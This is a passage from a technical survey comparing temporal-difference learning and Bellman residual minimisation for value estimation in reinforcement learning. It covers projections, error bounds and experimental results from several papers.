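Both answers are closest to the true values in some sense. Schoknecht showed this by rewriting what each method minimises in terms of the value errors f = v̂ − v. Since r = Lv, the Bellman error is e = −Lf, and therefore

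- mean squared Bellman error: e′Ξe = f′(L′ΞL)f
- squared length of the average TD update: (Φ′Ξe)′(Φ′Ξe) = f′(L′ΞΦΦ′ΞL)f

The ordinary mean squared value error is f′Ξf, so only the matrix in the middle differs. Minimising any of the three projects the true values onto the representable functions, but each uses its own measure of distance. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the value errors in the two states, the measures in the example with γ = 0.8 are

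- closest fit: ½f₁² + ½f₂²
- residual minimisation: ½(f₁ − 0.8f₂)² + ½(0.2f₂)²
- TD: ¼(f₁ − 0.4f₂)²

If both estimates are too low by 1, the mean squared error is 1 but the mean squared Bellman error is only 0.04. If one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the mean squared error is still 1, but the mean squared Bellman error rises to 1.64. Residual minimisation therefore penalises an error less when a state shares it with its successor, which is how it can settle on estimates that are too low by 3.2 and 3.5. In general, the same error c in every state adds only (1 − γ)²c² to the mean squared Bellman error, so the penalty for shared errors shrinks as γ approaches 1.

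TD's measure is zero whenever f₁ = 0.4f₂. The estimates at the TD fixed point are too high by 6 and 15, and 6 = 0.4 × 15, so TD measures their distance from the true values as zero. Whenever there are fewer features than states, TD's measure is a semi-norm, meaning that it can be zero for a nonzero vector, and it is always zero for the error at the TD solution. The residual measure is a true norm because L is invertible and every state has positive weight.

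Other measures are also zero at the TD fixed point. Placing any positive definite matrix between Φ and Φ′ in the formula gives one, and choosing (Φ′ΞΦ)⁻¹ as that matrix gives the squared projected Bellman error.

### Projecting at an angle

Scherrer found an equivalent description that keeps one measure of distance and changes the direction of the projection. An ordinary projection drops a perpendicular onto the set of representable functions, whereas an oblique projection arrives at a slant. Let X be a matrix with one row per state and as many columns as there are features. The projection is

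Π_X = Φ(X′Φ)⁻¹X′

The projection sends a vector to the representable function whose difference from that vector is orthogonal to the columns of X. Orthogonality here has its ordinary sense, because X already includes any weighting of states. When X = ΞΦ, this is the usual projection Π. *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* (2017) gives the condition for such a projection to exist, which is that no nonzero combination of the columns of X is orthogonal to all the features.

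Scherrer showed that both methods solve the equation

v̂ = Π_X Tv̂

with X = ΞΦ for TD and X = ΞLΦ for residual minimisation. Subtracting v̂ from both sides leaves Π_X e = 0, which means X′e = 0, and these are the two orthogonality conditions again. So residual minimisation also has a fixed-point equation, even though its usual definition is as a minimum. Equations of this type are much older than reinforcement learning. For TD's version, *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points to a long history in numerical computation under the name Galerkin approximation.

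The fixed-point description fails when X′Φ is singular. For residual minimisation, this matrix is the transpose of TD's matrix Φ′ΞLΦ, so in the example neither projection exists at γ = 5/6. The Bellman error is still smallest at w = 0.6, but the oblique equation can't express that solution.

Each solution is also an oblique projection of the true values themselves. Because e = −Lf, the condition X′e = 0 is the same as (L′X)′f = 0, and therefore

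v̂ = Π_{L′X} v

This form has no gap for residual minimisation, because its matrix X′LΦ is always invertible when no feature is redundant. In the example with γ = 0.8, the conditions on the Bellman errors e₁ and e₂ and on the value errors f₁ and f₂ are

| | Condition on Bellman errors | Condition on value errors | Angle between L′X and the feature | Squared value error, relative to the smallest |
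|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest fit | e₁ + 14e₂ = 0 | f₁ + 2f₂ = 0 | 0° | 1 |
| TD fixed point | e₁ + 2e₂ = 0 | 5f₁ − 2f₂ = 0 | 85° | 145 |
| Smallest Bellman error | 3e₁ − 2e₂ = 0 | 15f₁ − 14f₂ = 0 | 74° | 12.5 |

TD reaches w = 10 because its condition on the value errors requires 5v̂(1) − 2v̂(2) to equal 5v(1) − 2v(2), which is 5 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 10. The same combination of the features is only 5 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 1, so w has to be 10. The direction (5, −2) is nearly perpendicular to the feature (1, 2), so TD's projection gives estimates far from the true values. At γ = 5/6 the two are exactly perpendicular, and no w satisfies the condition.

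With equal weights and one feature, the relative error in the last column is 1 divided by the squared cosine of the angle. Scherrer noticed that this error is the same for all rewards in this problem. This is because both methods reproduce the representable part of the true values exactly, so only the remainder can cause an error, and with two states and one feature the remainder is always a multiple of (2, −1). In larger problems the remainder can point in many directions, so the angles give only a worst case.

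### Why neither method uses the best direction

The closest fit also belongs to this family. It corresponds to

X* = L′⁻¹ΞΦ

because L′X* is then ΞΦ, the direction of the ordinary perpendicular. Scherrer observes that neither method uses X*, and takes this as support for the finding that neither is always better.

We can see what the best direction would require by writing out its condition on the Bellman errors, Φ′ΞL⁻¹e = 0, and expanding the inverse:

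L⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

Multiplying the Bellman error e by L⁻¹ sums the discounted Bellman errors over the future from each state, which gives v − v̂. TD's condition, Φ′Ξe = 0, uses only the first term of that sum, e itself.

In the example, a run that starts in state 2 stays there forever and makes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 discounted visits. A run from state 1 visits state 1 once and makes 4 discounted visits to state 2. Multiplying the visits to state 2 by the feature of each run's starting state (2 for state 2, 1 for state 1) shows that the Bellman error in state 2 should count 2 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 14 times as much as the error in state 1. TD counts it only twice as much. Residual minimisation gives the two errors weights of opposite sign, so at its solution the errors have the same sign and can't cancel.

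A learner can get the full series from long runs, as the Monte Carlo method does. The TD(λ) methods mix targets from different numbers of steps ahead. They range from TD(0) at λ = 0 to the closest fit at λ = 1, but Scherrer notes that λ = 1 requires endlessly long runs and usually gives noisy estimates.

With off-policy data the noise can be much worse. *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* tested a small problem in which values of λ above 0.9 gave considerably better answers than small ones. TD(1) keeps a running record of past features, which it rescales at each step to correct for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that generated the data. Here, each trip around one loop of states multiplied the record by 1.6⁴ × 0.9⁶, or about 3.5. Repeated trips therefore produced enormous spikes, though most of the record's values were moderate.

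### When the agent also chooses actions

So far the policy has been fixed, which makes the Bellman operator linear apart from the constant r. When the agent seeks the best policy, the operator contains a maximum over next actions. Lee and Yang extend the geometry to this case, using equal weights and linear features of the state and action.

The possible weights then fall into regions, one for each greedy policy (the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate). Within a region the policy is fixed, so the loss is quadratic, as before. Across regions the loss is continuous but generally no longer convex. It can have kinks where two actions tie, and gradient descent can stop at points that aren't the global minimum.

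At every such stopping point, the Bellman error is orthogonal to the columns of LΦ, where L now uses the transitions of the greedy policy, or of a mixture of greedy policies if there are ties. The learned values then solve an oblique projected equation, if the projection exists. Lee and Yang prove that at least one stopping point always exists and that a suitable form of gradient descent approaches only such points.

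According to *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) constructed problems in which the ordinary projected equation has several solutions even though the features can represent the true values. Lee and Yang show that the squared Bellman error is always at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance from the true values, so in such problems it is zero only at the true values. But they don't guarantee that gradient descent will reach that minimum rather than another stopping point.

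## Which of the two solutions is closer to the true values?

In the example with features 1 and 2, residual minimisation came much closer to the true values than TD learning, but TD is closer on other problems. Much depends on how the states are weighted. With on-policy weighting, TD has a much stronger guarantee than residual minimisation. With other weightings, only residual minimisation has a general guarantee.

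A convenient yardstick is the approximation factor, which divides the value error ‖v̂ − v‖ξ of a solution by the smallest value error that the features allow, ‖Πv − v‖ξ. The closest fit has a factor of 1. In the example at γ = 0.8, the factors are 12.0 for TD and 3.5 for residual minimisation. (Squaring them gives the ratios of 145 and 12.5 from the previous section.)

### From Bellman errors to value errors

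If e is the vector of Bellman errors, the errors in the values are

v − v̂ = L⁻¹e = e + γPe + γ²P²e + …

Each row of P adds up to 1, so multiplying by P only averages the entries of e and can't increase the largest one. The terms are therefore at most 1, γ, γ² and so on times the largest Bellman error, which gives a bound that Scherrer credits to Williams and Baird (1993):

largest value error ≤ largest Bellman error / (1 − γ)

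The example reaches this limit exactly. At the residual-minimising solution, state 2 has a Bellman error of 0.692 and a value error of 3.46, five times as much. State 2 leads only to itself, so the same error recurs at every step.

Residual minimisation reduces a weighted average of squares, so it needs a bound in the weighted norm:

‖v − v̂‖ξ ≤ (√C/(1 − γ)) ‖Tv̂ − v̂‖ξ, where C is the largest value of P(s,s′)/ξ(s′)

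The concentration coefficient C is large when a likely transition leads to a state with little weight. A large Bellman error in such a state adds little to the loss, but it can cause large value errors in heavily weighted states that lead there. With equal weights on N states, C ranges from 1, when all transitions are equally likely, to N, when at least one transition is certain.

Scherrer's paper prints ξ(s), the weight of the state that the transition leaves, but the proof needs ξ(s′). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

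‖Px‖ξ² ≤ Σ ξ(s)P(s,s′)x(s′)² ≤ C Σ ξ(s′)x(s′)² = C‖x‖ξ²

where the middle step uses P(s,s′) ≤ Cξ(s′). The same argument works for every power of P.

With ξ(s) instead, the bound can fail. One counterexample has 100 states and γ = 0.5. State 1 has weight ½ and always leads to state 2. The other 99 states share the remaining weight equally, and each leads to all 100 states with equal probability. The reward is 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, and the value estimate is zero everywhere. The Bellman error is therefore 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, so its weighted norm is √(1/198), or 0.071. State 1's true value is at least 0.5, so the weighted value error is at least 0.35. The printed coefficient of 2 would limit this error to 0.20, while the correct coefficient of 198 gives a limit of 2.

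The bound also limits the approximation factor. The closest fit has a Bellman error of at most 1 + γ√C times its value error, and residual minimisation can't end with a larger Bellman error than the closest fit. Its factor is therefore at most

√C(1 + γ√C)/(1 − γ)

This is finite whenever every state has positive weight. In the example, C = 2, so the limit is 15, while the actual factor is 3.5.

### TD's on-policy guarantee

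With on-policy weighting, one more step doesn't change how often each state comes up, so the inequality above holds with C replaced by 1, and P can't lengthen any vector. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with linear features converges in this case and bounded the error of its limit. The sharper form of their bound is

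‖v̂ − v‖ξ ≤ (1/√(1 − γ²)) ‖Πv − v‖ξ

The proof starts from v̂ = ΠTv̂ and Πv = ΠTv. Subtracting them gives Πv − v̂ = γΠP(v − v̂), and since neither Π nor P lengthens a vector, this has length at most γ‖v − v̂‖ξ. The remaining error, v − Πv, is orthogonal to the features, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖v − v̂‖ξ² ≤ ‖v − Πv‖ξ² + γ²‖v − v̂‖ξ²

Moving the last term to the left gives the bound.

Yu and Bertsekas (2010) note in *Error Bounds for Approximations from Projected Linear Equations* that this limits the factor for the temporal-difference fixed point to 7.1 at γ = 0.99 and 22.4 at γ = 0.999. The corresponding on-policy limit for residual minimisation is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which gives 199 and 1,999 for the same values of γ.

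A method with a looser error bound isn't necessarily less accurate, but it can be. Suppose two states alternate forever with a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.8. Both states have a true value of 5, and on-policy weighting gives them equal weight. The table shows the results for two choices of a single feature, with each solution's approximation factor in brackets.

| Feature in states 1 and 2 | Closest fit | TD fixed point | Smallest Bellman error |
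|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 5.49, 4.39 (1) | 5, 4 (1.28) | 2.78, 2.22 (4.56) |
| 2 and 1 | 6, 3 (1) | 3.33, 1.67 (1.67) | 0.67, 0.33 (2.85) |

With features 5 and 4, the Bellman error in state 2 is 1 + 0.8 × 5w − 4w, which is 1 for every w. Residual minimisation cannot reduce this error, so it sets w = 0.56 to remove the error in state 1, which makes both value estimates far too low. The TD fixed point is w = 1, where the two errors offset each other.

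With features 2 and 1, TD's factor is exactly 1/√(1 − 0.8²), so no smaller constant would work for every on-policy problem with a discount of 0.8.

TD can be less accurate than residual minimisation even with on-policy weighting. In the two-state chain with one shared value, TD's mean squared value error was 0.0042, against 0.0041 for residual minimisation.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to every weighting

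The on-policy proof requires a single norm in which neither P nor Π can lengthen a vector. With off-policy weighting, P can lengthen a vector in the weighted norm by a factor of up to √C. If we measure length by the largest absolute entry instead, P cannot increase it, but Π can increase it by a factor of up to (1 + √N)/2.

In the example with features 1 and 2, applying P and then Π multiplies every representable function by 1.2. At γ = 5/6, multiplying by γ cancels this exactly, and the TD equation has no solution. TD's approximation factor grows without limit as γ approaches 5/6, although C is 2 throughout. So no formula in γ and C can bound TD's approximation factor as the one above does for residual minimisation.

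Scherrer mentions an exception for features whose projection only averages values, such as features that sort the states into groups with one shared value each. Averaging can't increase a vector's largest absolute entry, so the TD solution's largest value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the projection Πv, for any weighting of the states.

For other features, a bound has to use more information about the problem. Yu and Bertsekas (2008), in *New Error Bounds for Approximations from Projected Linear Equations*, gave what they believed were the first bounds that apply off-policy. They start from an exact relation, which holds whenever the TD equation has a unique solution:

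v − v̂ = (I − γΠP)⁻¹(v − Πv)

They then bound how much the inverse matrix can magnify the smallest possible error. Their simpler bound uses mostly quantities that least-squares TD already estimates. A sharper version also uses the fact that v − Πv is orthogonal to the features, but it requires another matrix that can be hard to estimate. At γ = 0.8 in the example, the simpler bound is 28.3 and the sharper one is 12.0, which is TD's actual factor. The sharper bound is always exact for the worst possible rewards. Scherrer derived the same numbers from the geometry of oblique projections, with one formula for both methods.

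### When later states can be represented exactly

TD also gives later states their true values, whatever the weighting, if those states lead only to each other and each has its own feature (see the previous section). Residual minimisation distorts those values to reduce the Bellman errors in the earlier states, which have to share features.

If the earlier states lead straight into the later group, TD's targets for the earlier states are their true values, so TD's fit is ordinary regression, which gives the closest fit. Scherrer traces the idea to a three-state example that Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 2009, in which TD finds the closest fit and residual minimisation doesn't.

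The A-presplit example has this structure, with B and C as the later states. TD values them correctly at 1 and 0, while residual minimisation gives 3/4 and 1/4 when the A states have half the weight. If the A states have a share p of the weight, residual minimisation gives 1 − p/2 and p/2. At p = 0.9 these values are 0.55 and 0.45, so the estimated difference between a state that earns a reward and one that earns nothing is 0.1 instead of 1. An agent using these estimates would choose C over B for an extra reward of only 0.2.

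This advantage applies only to the later states. If the earlier states also lead to one another, their weighting can still make the TD equation for their values nearly singular, and TD's estimates of those values can then be very poor.

### Random chains

Scherrer also compared the two solutions on randomly generated chains of 2 to 30 states with random rewards. From each state, the process moves to the next with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise stays where it is. The last state leads only to itself.

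For every chain length, Scherrer tried every number of features from one up to the number of states. For each of these settings, Scherrer combined 20 random sets of features, each with a random weighting of states, with 20 random chains, making 400 combinations. Across discount factors of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, this gave about 742,000 problems. Scherrer calculated the true values, the closest fit and both solutions exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

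TD was closer to the true values in more than half of the problems, consistently across the settings. But the average ratio of TD's error to residual minimisation's error was above 1. When TD had the larger error, the gap between the two methods was usually wider than when it had the smaller one. Plotted against the numbers of states and features, TD's average error relative to the closest fit had many sharp spikes, while residual minimisation's varied smoothly. Scherrer attributes the spikes to TD's instability and calls it the riskier method.

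Whether TD is worse on average depends heavily on how the error ratios are averaged. Ratios of 10 in one problem and 1/10 in another have a mean of about 5, although neither method is ahead overall. Random features and weightings can bring TD's matrix arbitrarily close to singular, so a few extreme problems can dominate the mean. The median ratio was below 1 because TD had the smaller error in more than half the problems. The separate comparison with the closest fit is better evidence that TD's failures were unusually large.

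The experiment used random state weightings, which are off-policy, so it tested TD in a setting where TD has no general guarantee. On-policy weighting would put all the weight on the last state of these chains, because the process eventually reaches that state and stays there.

Scherrer also tested whether the problem-specific bounds could be used to predict the better method, by choosing the one with the lower bound. They were of little use unless there were nearly as many features as states. The bounds are exact for the worst possible rewards, but the rewards in a given problem may be far from the worst for either method.

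### Learning from a single sequence

The results so far compare the solutions that the two methods eventually reach, while Li (2008), in *A Worst-Case Comparison between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, compared the errors they make as they learn. The analysis makes no assumptions about probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the features and rewards. It divides an algorithm's total squared error over a long sequence by the total for the best fixed weights. The table gives upper bounds on this ratio for very long sequences with well-chosen step sizes.

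| | Squared prediction errors | Squared TD errors |
|---|---|---|
| TD | 1/(1 − γ²) | (1 + 2γ)²/(1 − γ)² |
| Residual gradient | (1 + 2γ)²/(1 − γ)² | 1 |

A prediction error here is the difference between an estimate and the discounted rewards that followed. At γ = 0.9, the bound on these errors is 5.3 for TD and 784 for the residual gradient. The analysis uses a variant of TD(0) that rescales each step, but this variant behaved almost identically to standard TD(0) in Li's experiments.

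TD has a guarantee here even against an adversary because the features form a single sequence. After updating a state, the learner updates the state that follows it, so the adversary can't skip the transitions out of a state the way off-policy training does in Baird's star problem.

Li left open whether any sequence of features and rewards could make the algorithms' errors as large as these bounds allow, so Li ran two experiments for further evidence. One used a ring of ten states with five random features and rewards drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. In the other, an agent crossed a square by moving north or east at random and was penalised for stepping into puddles. Each algorithm used its best step size, and Li averaged the results over 500 runs. TD made more accurate predictions, while the residual gradient had smaller TD errors, and these gaps mostly widened as γ approached 1.

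In the ring, every true value is zero and the features can represent this, so both methods have the same target. The difference between their results there must come from how they learn within the 500 steps of each run. In the puddle problem, the moves are random and the residual gradient uses only one next state, so it descends the mean squared TD error instead of the mean squared Bellman error.

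### Could another method do better?

A large approximation factor may reflect the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness of the method. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020) proved in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* that, with on-policy data, no method can guarantee a squared factor below a constant times 1/(1 − γ) when the number of states is at least of the order of the square of the number of observed transitions. TD's squared factor is at most 1/(1 − γ²), so it is within a constant multiple of the best possible in this setting.

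The argument relies on the problem being so large that a learner rarely sees the same state twice. If the learner had far more transitions than states, it could estimate r and P, solve for v and project the result, which would bring the factor close to 1.

Many problems are easier than the worst case. For a single feature, the squared factor that Mou and colleagues derive for TD is

1 + γ²(1 − ρ²)/(1 − γρ)²

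where ρ is the average product of the feature's values in successive states, divided by its average square. This is 1 for a constant feature (ρ = 1) and 1 + γ² if successive values are unrelated (ρ = 0). It is largest at ρ = γ, where it equals 1/(1 − γ²). The alternating states with features 2 and 1 are exactly this worst case, because ρ is 2/2.5 = 0.8.

In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) asked the same question for off-policy data, but with unlimited transitions. If the data include every state and the learner can tell the states apart, it can calculate v and project it, so the best factor is 1. In their other settings, where the data leave out some states or the learner sees only features, no method can improve on TD's worst-case factor in the weighted norm by more than a constant, at least when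 that factor is large.

One of their constructions shows why. Two processes each have two states that look alike, with equal weights, and γ = 0.9:

- In one, state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, which gives 0 and leads to itself. The true values are 1 and 0, so the closest shared value is 0.5.
- In the other, both states give a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Both are worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

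The two processes produce identical data. A learner has to answer 5, because any other answer has an infinite approximation factor in the process where 5 is exactly right. In the other process, 5 has a factor of about 9. TD and residual minimisation both give 5 in each process, so the choice of method makes no difference here.

The result changes if the learner needs to limit the largest error in any state. Amortila and colleagues show that the best possible factor is then 2/(1 − γ) when the data cover every state but the learner is given only their features. A learner can achieve this factor by treating all states with the same features as one state and solving the smaller problem. TD with linear features can be arbitrarily worse, because its matrix may still be nearly singular.

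These are worst-case results over families of problems, so they don't show that TD is the best choice for every problem in a family. In the example with features 1 and 2, TD has a factor of 12 and residual minimisation has a factor of 3.5, while a learner that can tell the two states apart could reach a factor of 1.

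## Does a small Bellman error mean accurate values or a good policy?

The Bellman error is an imperfect substitute for the value error, which a learner can't measure without the true values. The Bellman error is zero in every state only when the values are exactly right, but very inaccurate values can still have a small Bellman error. If the data leave out relevant states, inaccurate values can even have a Bellman error of zero everywhere in the data.

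### Errors that cancel

If f = v̂ − v is the vector of value errors, the Bellman error is −Lf, as earlier sections showed. With its sign reversed, it is

v̂ − Tv̂ = f − γPf

The size of the Bellman error at a state is the gap between the value error there and the discounted average value error one step later. These two errors mostly cancel when they have the same sign and add up when they have opposite signs.

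Value estimates with a smaller Bellman error can be further from the true values. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 100. The Bellman error then has size 100 − 99 = 1 in every state. Now suppose instead that two states lead to each other, and that one estimate is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1. The Bellman error has size 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 in both states, about twice as large, even though these estimates are 100 times closer to the true values.

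*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in every environment, one can construct two value functions such that the first has a larger value error than the second in every state but a smaller Bellman error on average. Both gaps can be arbitrarily large.

As shown in the previous section, the largest value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues add that it is at least 1/(1 + γ) times the largest Bellman error. If γ = 0.99 and the largest Bellman error is 1, the largest value error could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

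The paper states the same limits for averages that weight states by their discounted visits from the start, but the upper limit can fail for these averages. If a run passes through a long chain of states and only the 200th has a Bellman error, the average value error is 200 times the average Bellman error, above the limit of 100. The limits hold for a plain average along a run that ends, which is the average that matters for the next experiment.

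### A run with nothing missing

Fujimoto and colleagues trained neural networks to evaluate expert policies for five simulated robots. The simulator and the policies are deterministic, so double sampling isn't an issue. They compared three methods:

- residual minimisation, with the complete gradient
- fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), a relative of TD learning that fits the estimates to targets from a slowly updated copy of the network
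- the Monte Carlo method, which fits the estimates to the rewards that actually followed

In one experiment, each network learned from a single run of 1,000 transitions, so the data contained every state that mattered. The table gives the average size of the Bellman error, then of the value error.

| Robot | Residual minimisation | FQE | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
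| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

On HalfCheetah, ranking the methods by Bellman error exactly reverses their ranking by value error. Plots of the errors along the run show that this happens because residual minimisation left long stretches of states with similar value errors, which cancel in the Bellman error.

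This happens because functions far from the true values can have almost as low a loss as the true values, and a learner that stops a little early may stop at one of them. On Ant, residual minimisation ended with the largest Bellman error of the three methods, so it had clearly not finished minimising. Gaps in the data can't explain the result, because there were none. The minimum of the loss is also in the right place, since the true values have no Bellman error on a complete deterministic run, and the Monte Carlo results show that the network could come close to them.

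The Bellman error was more useful for comparing networks trained by the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues used residual minimisation to train 60 networks per robot on various datasets, then measured each network's Bellman error and value error on the expert's own runs. The correlation between the two errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. They suggest that networks from one method tend to be wrong in similar ways, so about the same share of their errors cancels. On slightly noisy data, the correlation was negative for all five robots, ranging from −0.46 to −0.83.

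### When the data have gaps

Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the data consist of one transition from state 1 to state 2. With γ = 0.99, estimates of 99 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 have no Bellman error on this transition, and neither do estimates of 990 and 1,000. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluated policy can reach a state-action pair missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation on all the data.

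Off-policy data nearly always have such gaps, because the evaluated policy takes actions that the policy that collected the data didn't take. To measure the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues collected a million transitions per dataset from increasingly noisy versions of the expert. At noise level 0.5, half the actions were random and the rest had random noise added. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error, followed by the average value error as a percentage of the average true value.

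| Robot | Residual minimisation, expert data | FQE, expert data | Residual minimisation, noisy data | FQE, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96, 3% | 38.96, 3% | 0.09, 50% | 144.04, 25% |
| Hopper | 0.17, 8% | 0.09, 1% | 0.23, 63% | 169.78, 22% |
| Walker2d | <0.01, <1% | 0.05, <1% | 0.26, 43% | 35.38, 21% |
| Ant | 2.54, 16% | 37.95, 11% | 0.35, 56% | 343.37, 30% |
| Humanoid | 1.11, 6% | 45.58, 2% | 0.07, 63% | 483.69, 10% |

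Residual minimisation and FQE were both fairly accurate with the expert's own data. With noisy data, residual minimisation kept its Bellman error below 0.4 while its values were wrong by about half. On the noisiest datasets, it gave an expert policy and a much weaker one the same value, so its estimates hardly depended on the policy being evaluated. FQE had the smaller value error for every robot at every noise level, but it diverged in several HalfCheetah runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2, and the published averages exclude those runs.

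FQE's Bellman errors are large, but less so relative to the true values. A mean squared error of 484 corresponds to a typical error of 22, and the average true values range from about 390 to 1,380.

The gaps come from the data, and they affect TD methods too. In the example with one transition, FQE sets the value of state 1 to 0.99 times that of state 2, which is wrong unless the value of state 2 is right. FQE never adjusts the value of state 2 to improve the fit, so that value depends on how the network generalises from other states. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a round of FQE reduces the largest error on the data if the targets are already accurate enough. Residual minimisation instead changes the value of state 2 to match state 1, as in Saleh and Jiang's example with a missing action. This can push the values towards wrong answers that the data don't rule out.

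### Residuals with a maximum

If the agent chooses its own actions, the target uses the best next action. For action values Q, the Bellman operator becomes

(T\*Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over next actions. The optimal values Q\* are its only fixed point. Lee and Yang study the loss

J(w) = ½‖T\*Q − Q‖²

with equal weight on every pair of state and action. As an earlier section described, this loss is quadratic for as long as the greedy policy stays the same, but the pieces don't join into a single bowl.

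One of their examples makes the shape easy to see. There is one state with two actions, both of which earn −1 and lead back to the same state. A single weight gives the actions values of w and −w. Lee and Yang use a smoothed maximum, but the exact one is simpler. The larger estimate is |w|, so with γ = 0.9 both targets are 0.9|w| − 1, and the loss is

J(w) = (0.9|w| − 1)² + w²

This has two minima, at w ≈ 0.497 and w ≈ −0.497, where the loss is 0.55. Between them is a peak at w = 0, where the loss is 1. Both actions are really worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the closest that w and −w can come to this is w = 0. The most accurate values available are therefore at the top of the peak. (The smoothed version also has three stationary points, at 0 and about ±0.29.)

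At w = 0.497 the Bellman errors are −1.05 and −0.055, and the entries of LΦ under the greedy policy are 0.1 and −1.9. The two vectors are orthogonal, so this point solves an obliquely projected Bellman equation, just as the residual solution does for a fixed policy. Under the learned values, one action looks better than the other, but both are optimal, so the policy is unharmed here.

With a separate value for every state and action, Lee and Yang prove that Q\* is the only stationary point, even though the loss still isn't convex. In general, for n pairs of state and action,

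((1 − γ)²/2n) ‖Q − Q\*‖² ≤ J ≤ ((1 + γ)²n/2) ‖Q − Q\*‖²

The two bounds are very far apart. For 256 pairs and γ = 0.99, the upper multiple is 2.6 billion times the lower one.

A further bound concerns the policy. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, its true values fall short of the optimal ones by at most

(2γ/(1 − γ))√(2J)

At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of the root is 198, so the bound guarantees a shortfall below 1 only if √(2J), the length of the vector of Bellman errors, is below about 0.005. A small enough loss over all states and actions ensures a good policy, but approximate values may not be able to reach a loss that small.

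Lee and Yang tested the smoothed loss on FrozenLake, an 8 by 8 grid with holes to avoid and a goal to reach. They used 120 random features for the 256 state-action pairs and assumed known transition probabilities. Projected value iteration, which repeatedly applies the operator and then the projection, diverged. Gradient descent on the loss converged, and its policy reached the goal in 20.7% of 2,000 trials, compared with 0.0% for projected value iteration. This shows an advantage in stability, but a method that diverges is a weak baseline.

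They also trained neural networks with the residual method on five standard control tasks and compared them with DQN (deep Q-network), a neural-network version of Q-learning. Over five runs per task, the residual method was clearly better on CartPole and slightly better on Acrobot. DQN was better on the other three, and the residual method failed to learn on two of them, MountainCar and LunarLander. Saleh and Jiang had found residual minimisation competitive on MountainCar, so the outcome seems to depend on training details as well as the loss.

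### Which states the loss counts

Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) asked in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* whether an agent should minimise a residual or maximise its expected reward directly. To compare the two on equal terms, they defined the residual of a policy π as T\*v_π − v_π, where v_π holds the policy's true values. At each state, this is the gain from taking the best action once and then returning to π. It can't be negative, so its average needs no squaring and no second sample of the next state.

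Suppose the agent starts in state 1, which always leads to state 2, where it can take a reward of 1 or decline it. A policy that declines has a residual of 1 in state 2 but 0 in state 1, because changing only the action in state 1 would not help. If the loss puts all its weight on state 1, this policy's loss is 0. But its value from state 1 is also 0, when it could be 0.99, so directly maximising that value would rule the policy out.

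Geist and colleagues prove that the policy's average shortfall is at most C/(1 − γ) times its average residual. C is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how much weight the loss gives that state. In the example, C is infinite.

They tested this on 100 randomly generated problems with 30 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, running each method for 1,000 steps of gradient descent or ascent. They calculated the gradients exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. With equal weight on all states, both methods improved the policy, but direct maximisation improved it more, often while the residual was rising.

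In another test, they measured performance from only one starting state and varied the weighting of states so that C ranged from 1 to 25. Direct maximisation worked equally well for every C. Residual minimisation matched it only at C = 1, which requires weighting states by how often the optimal policy visits them. As C grew, residual minimisation's results worsened until its final policy was no better than the initial one, even though it always achieved a lower residual than direct maximisation.

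The agent can't know in advance which states the optimal policy will visit, so this is a serious limitation. It also differs from cancellation, because these residuals are never negative and come from a policy's true values. The loss measures one decision at a time, so it must give weight to every state where a mistake would matter. Direct maximisation uses whole runs, which pass through later states whether or not those states are given weight.

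### Networks that cancelled the reward

Yin, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, trained identical networks with both updates on four deterministic tasks (a grid world, Cart-Pole, Mountain-Car and Acrobot). Each network learned from a fixed dataset, and both methods started from the same initial weights. TD learned better policies on all four.

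In the grid world, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into a trap and −0.01 for every other step, with γ = 0.95. The residual gradient learned a bad policy in 38 of 80 runs, while TD never did. In one pair of runs, the residual gradient reached a loss of about 10⁻⁹ but learned a useless policy, while TD learned a good one with a loss of about 10⁻⁵.

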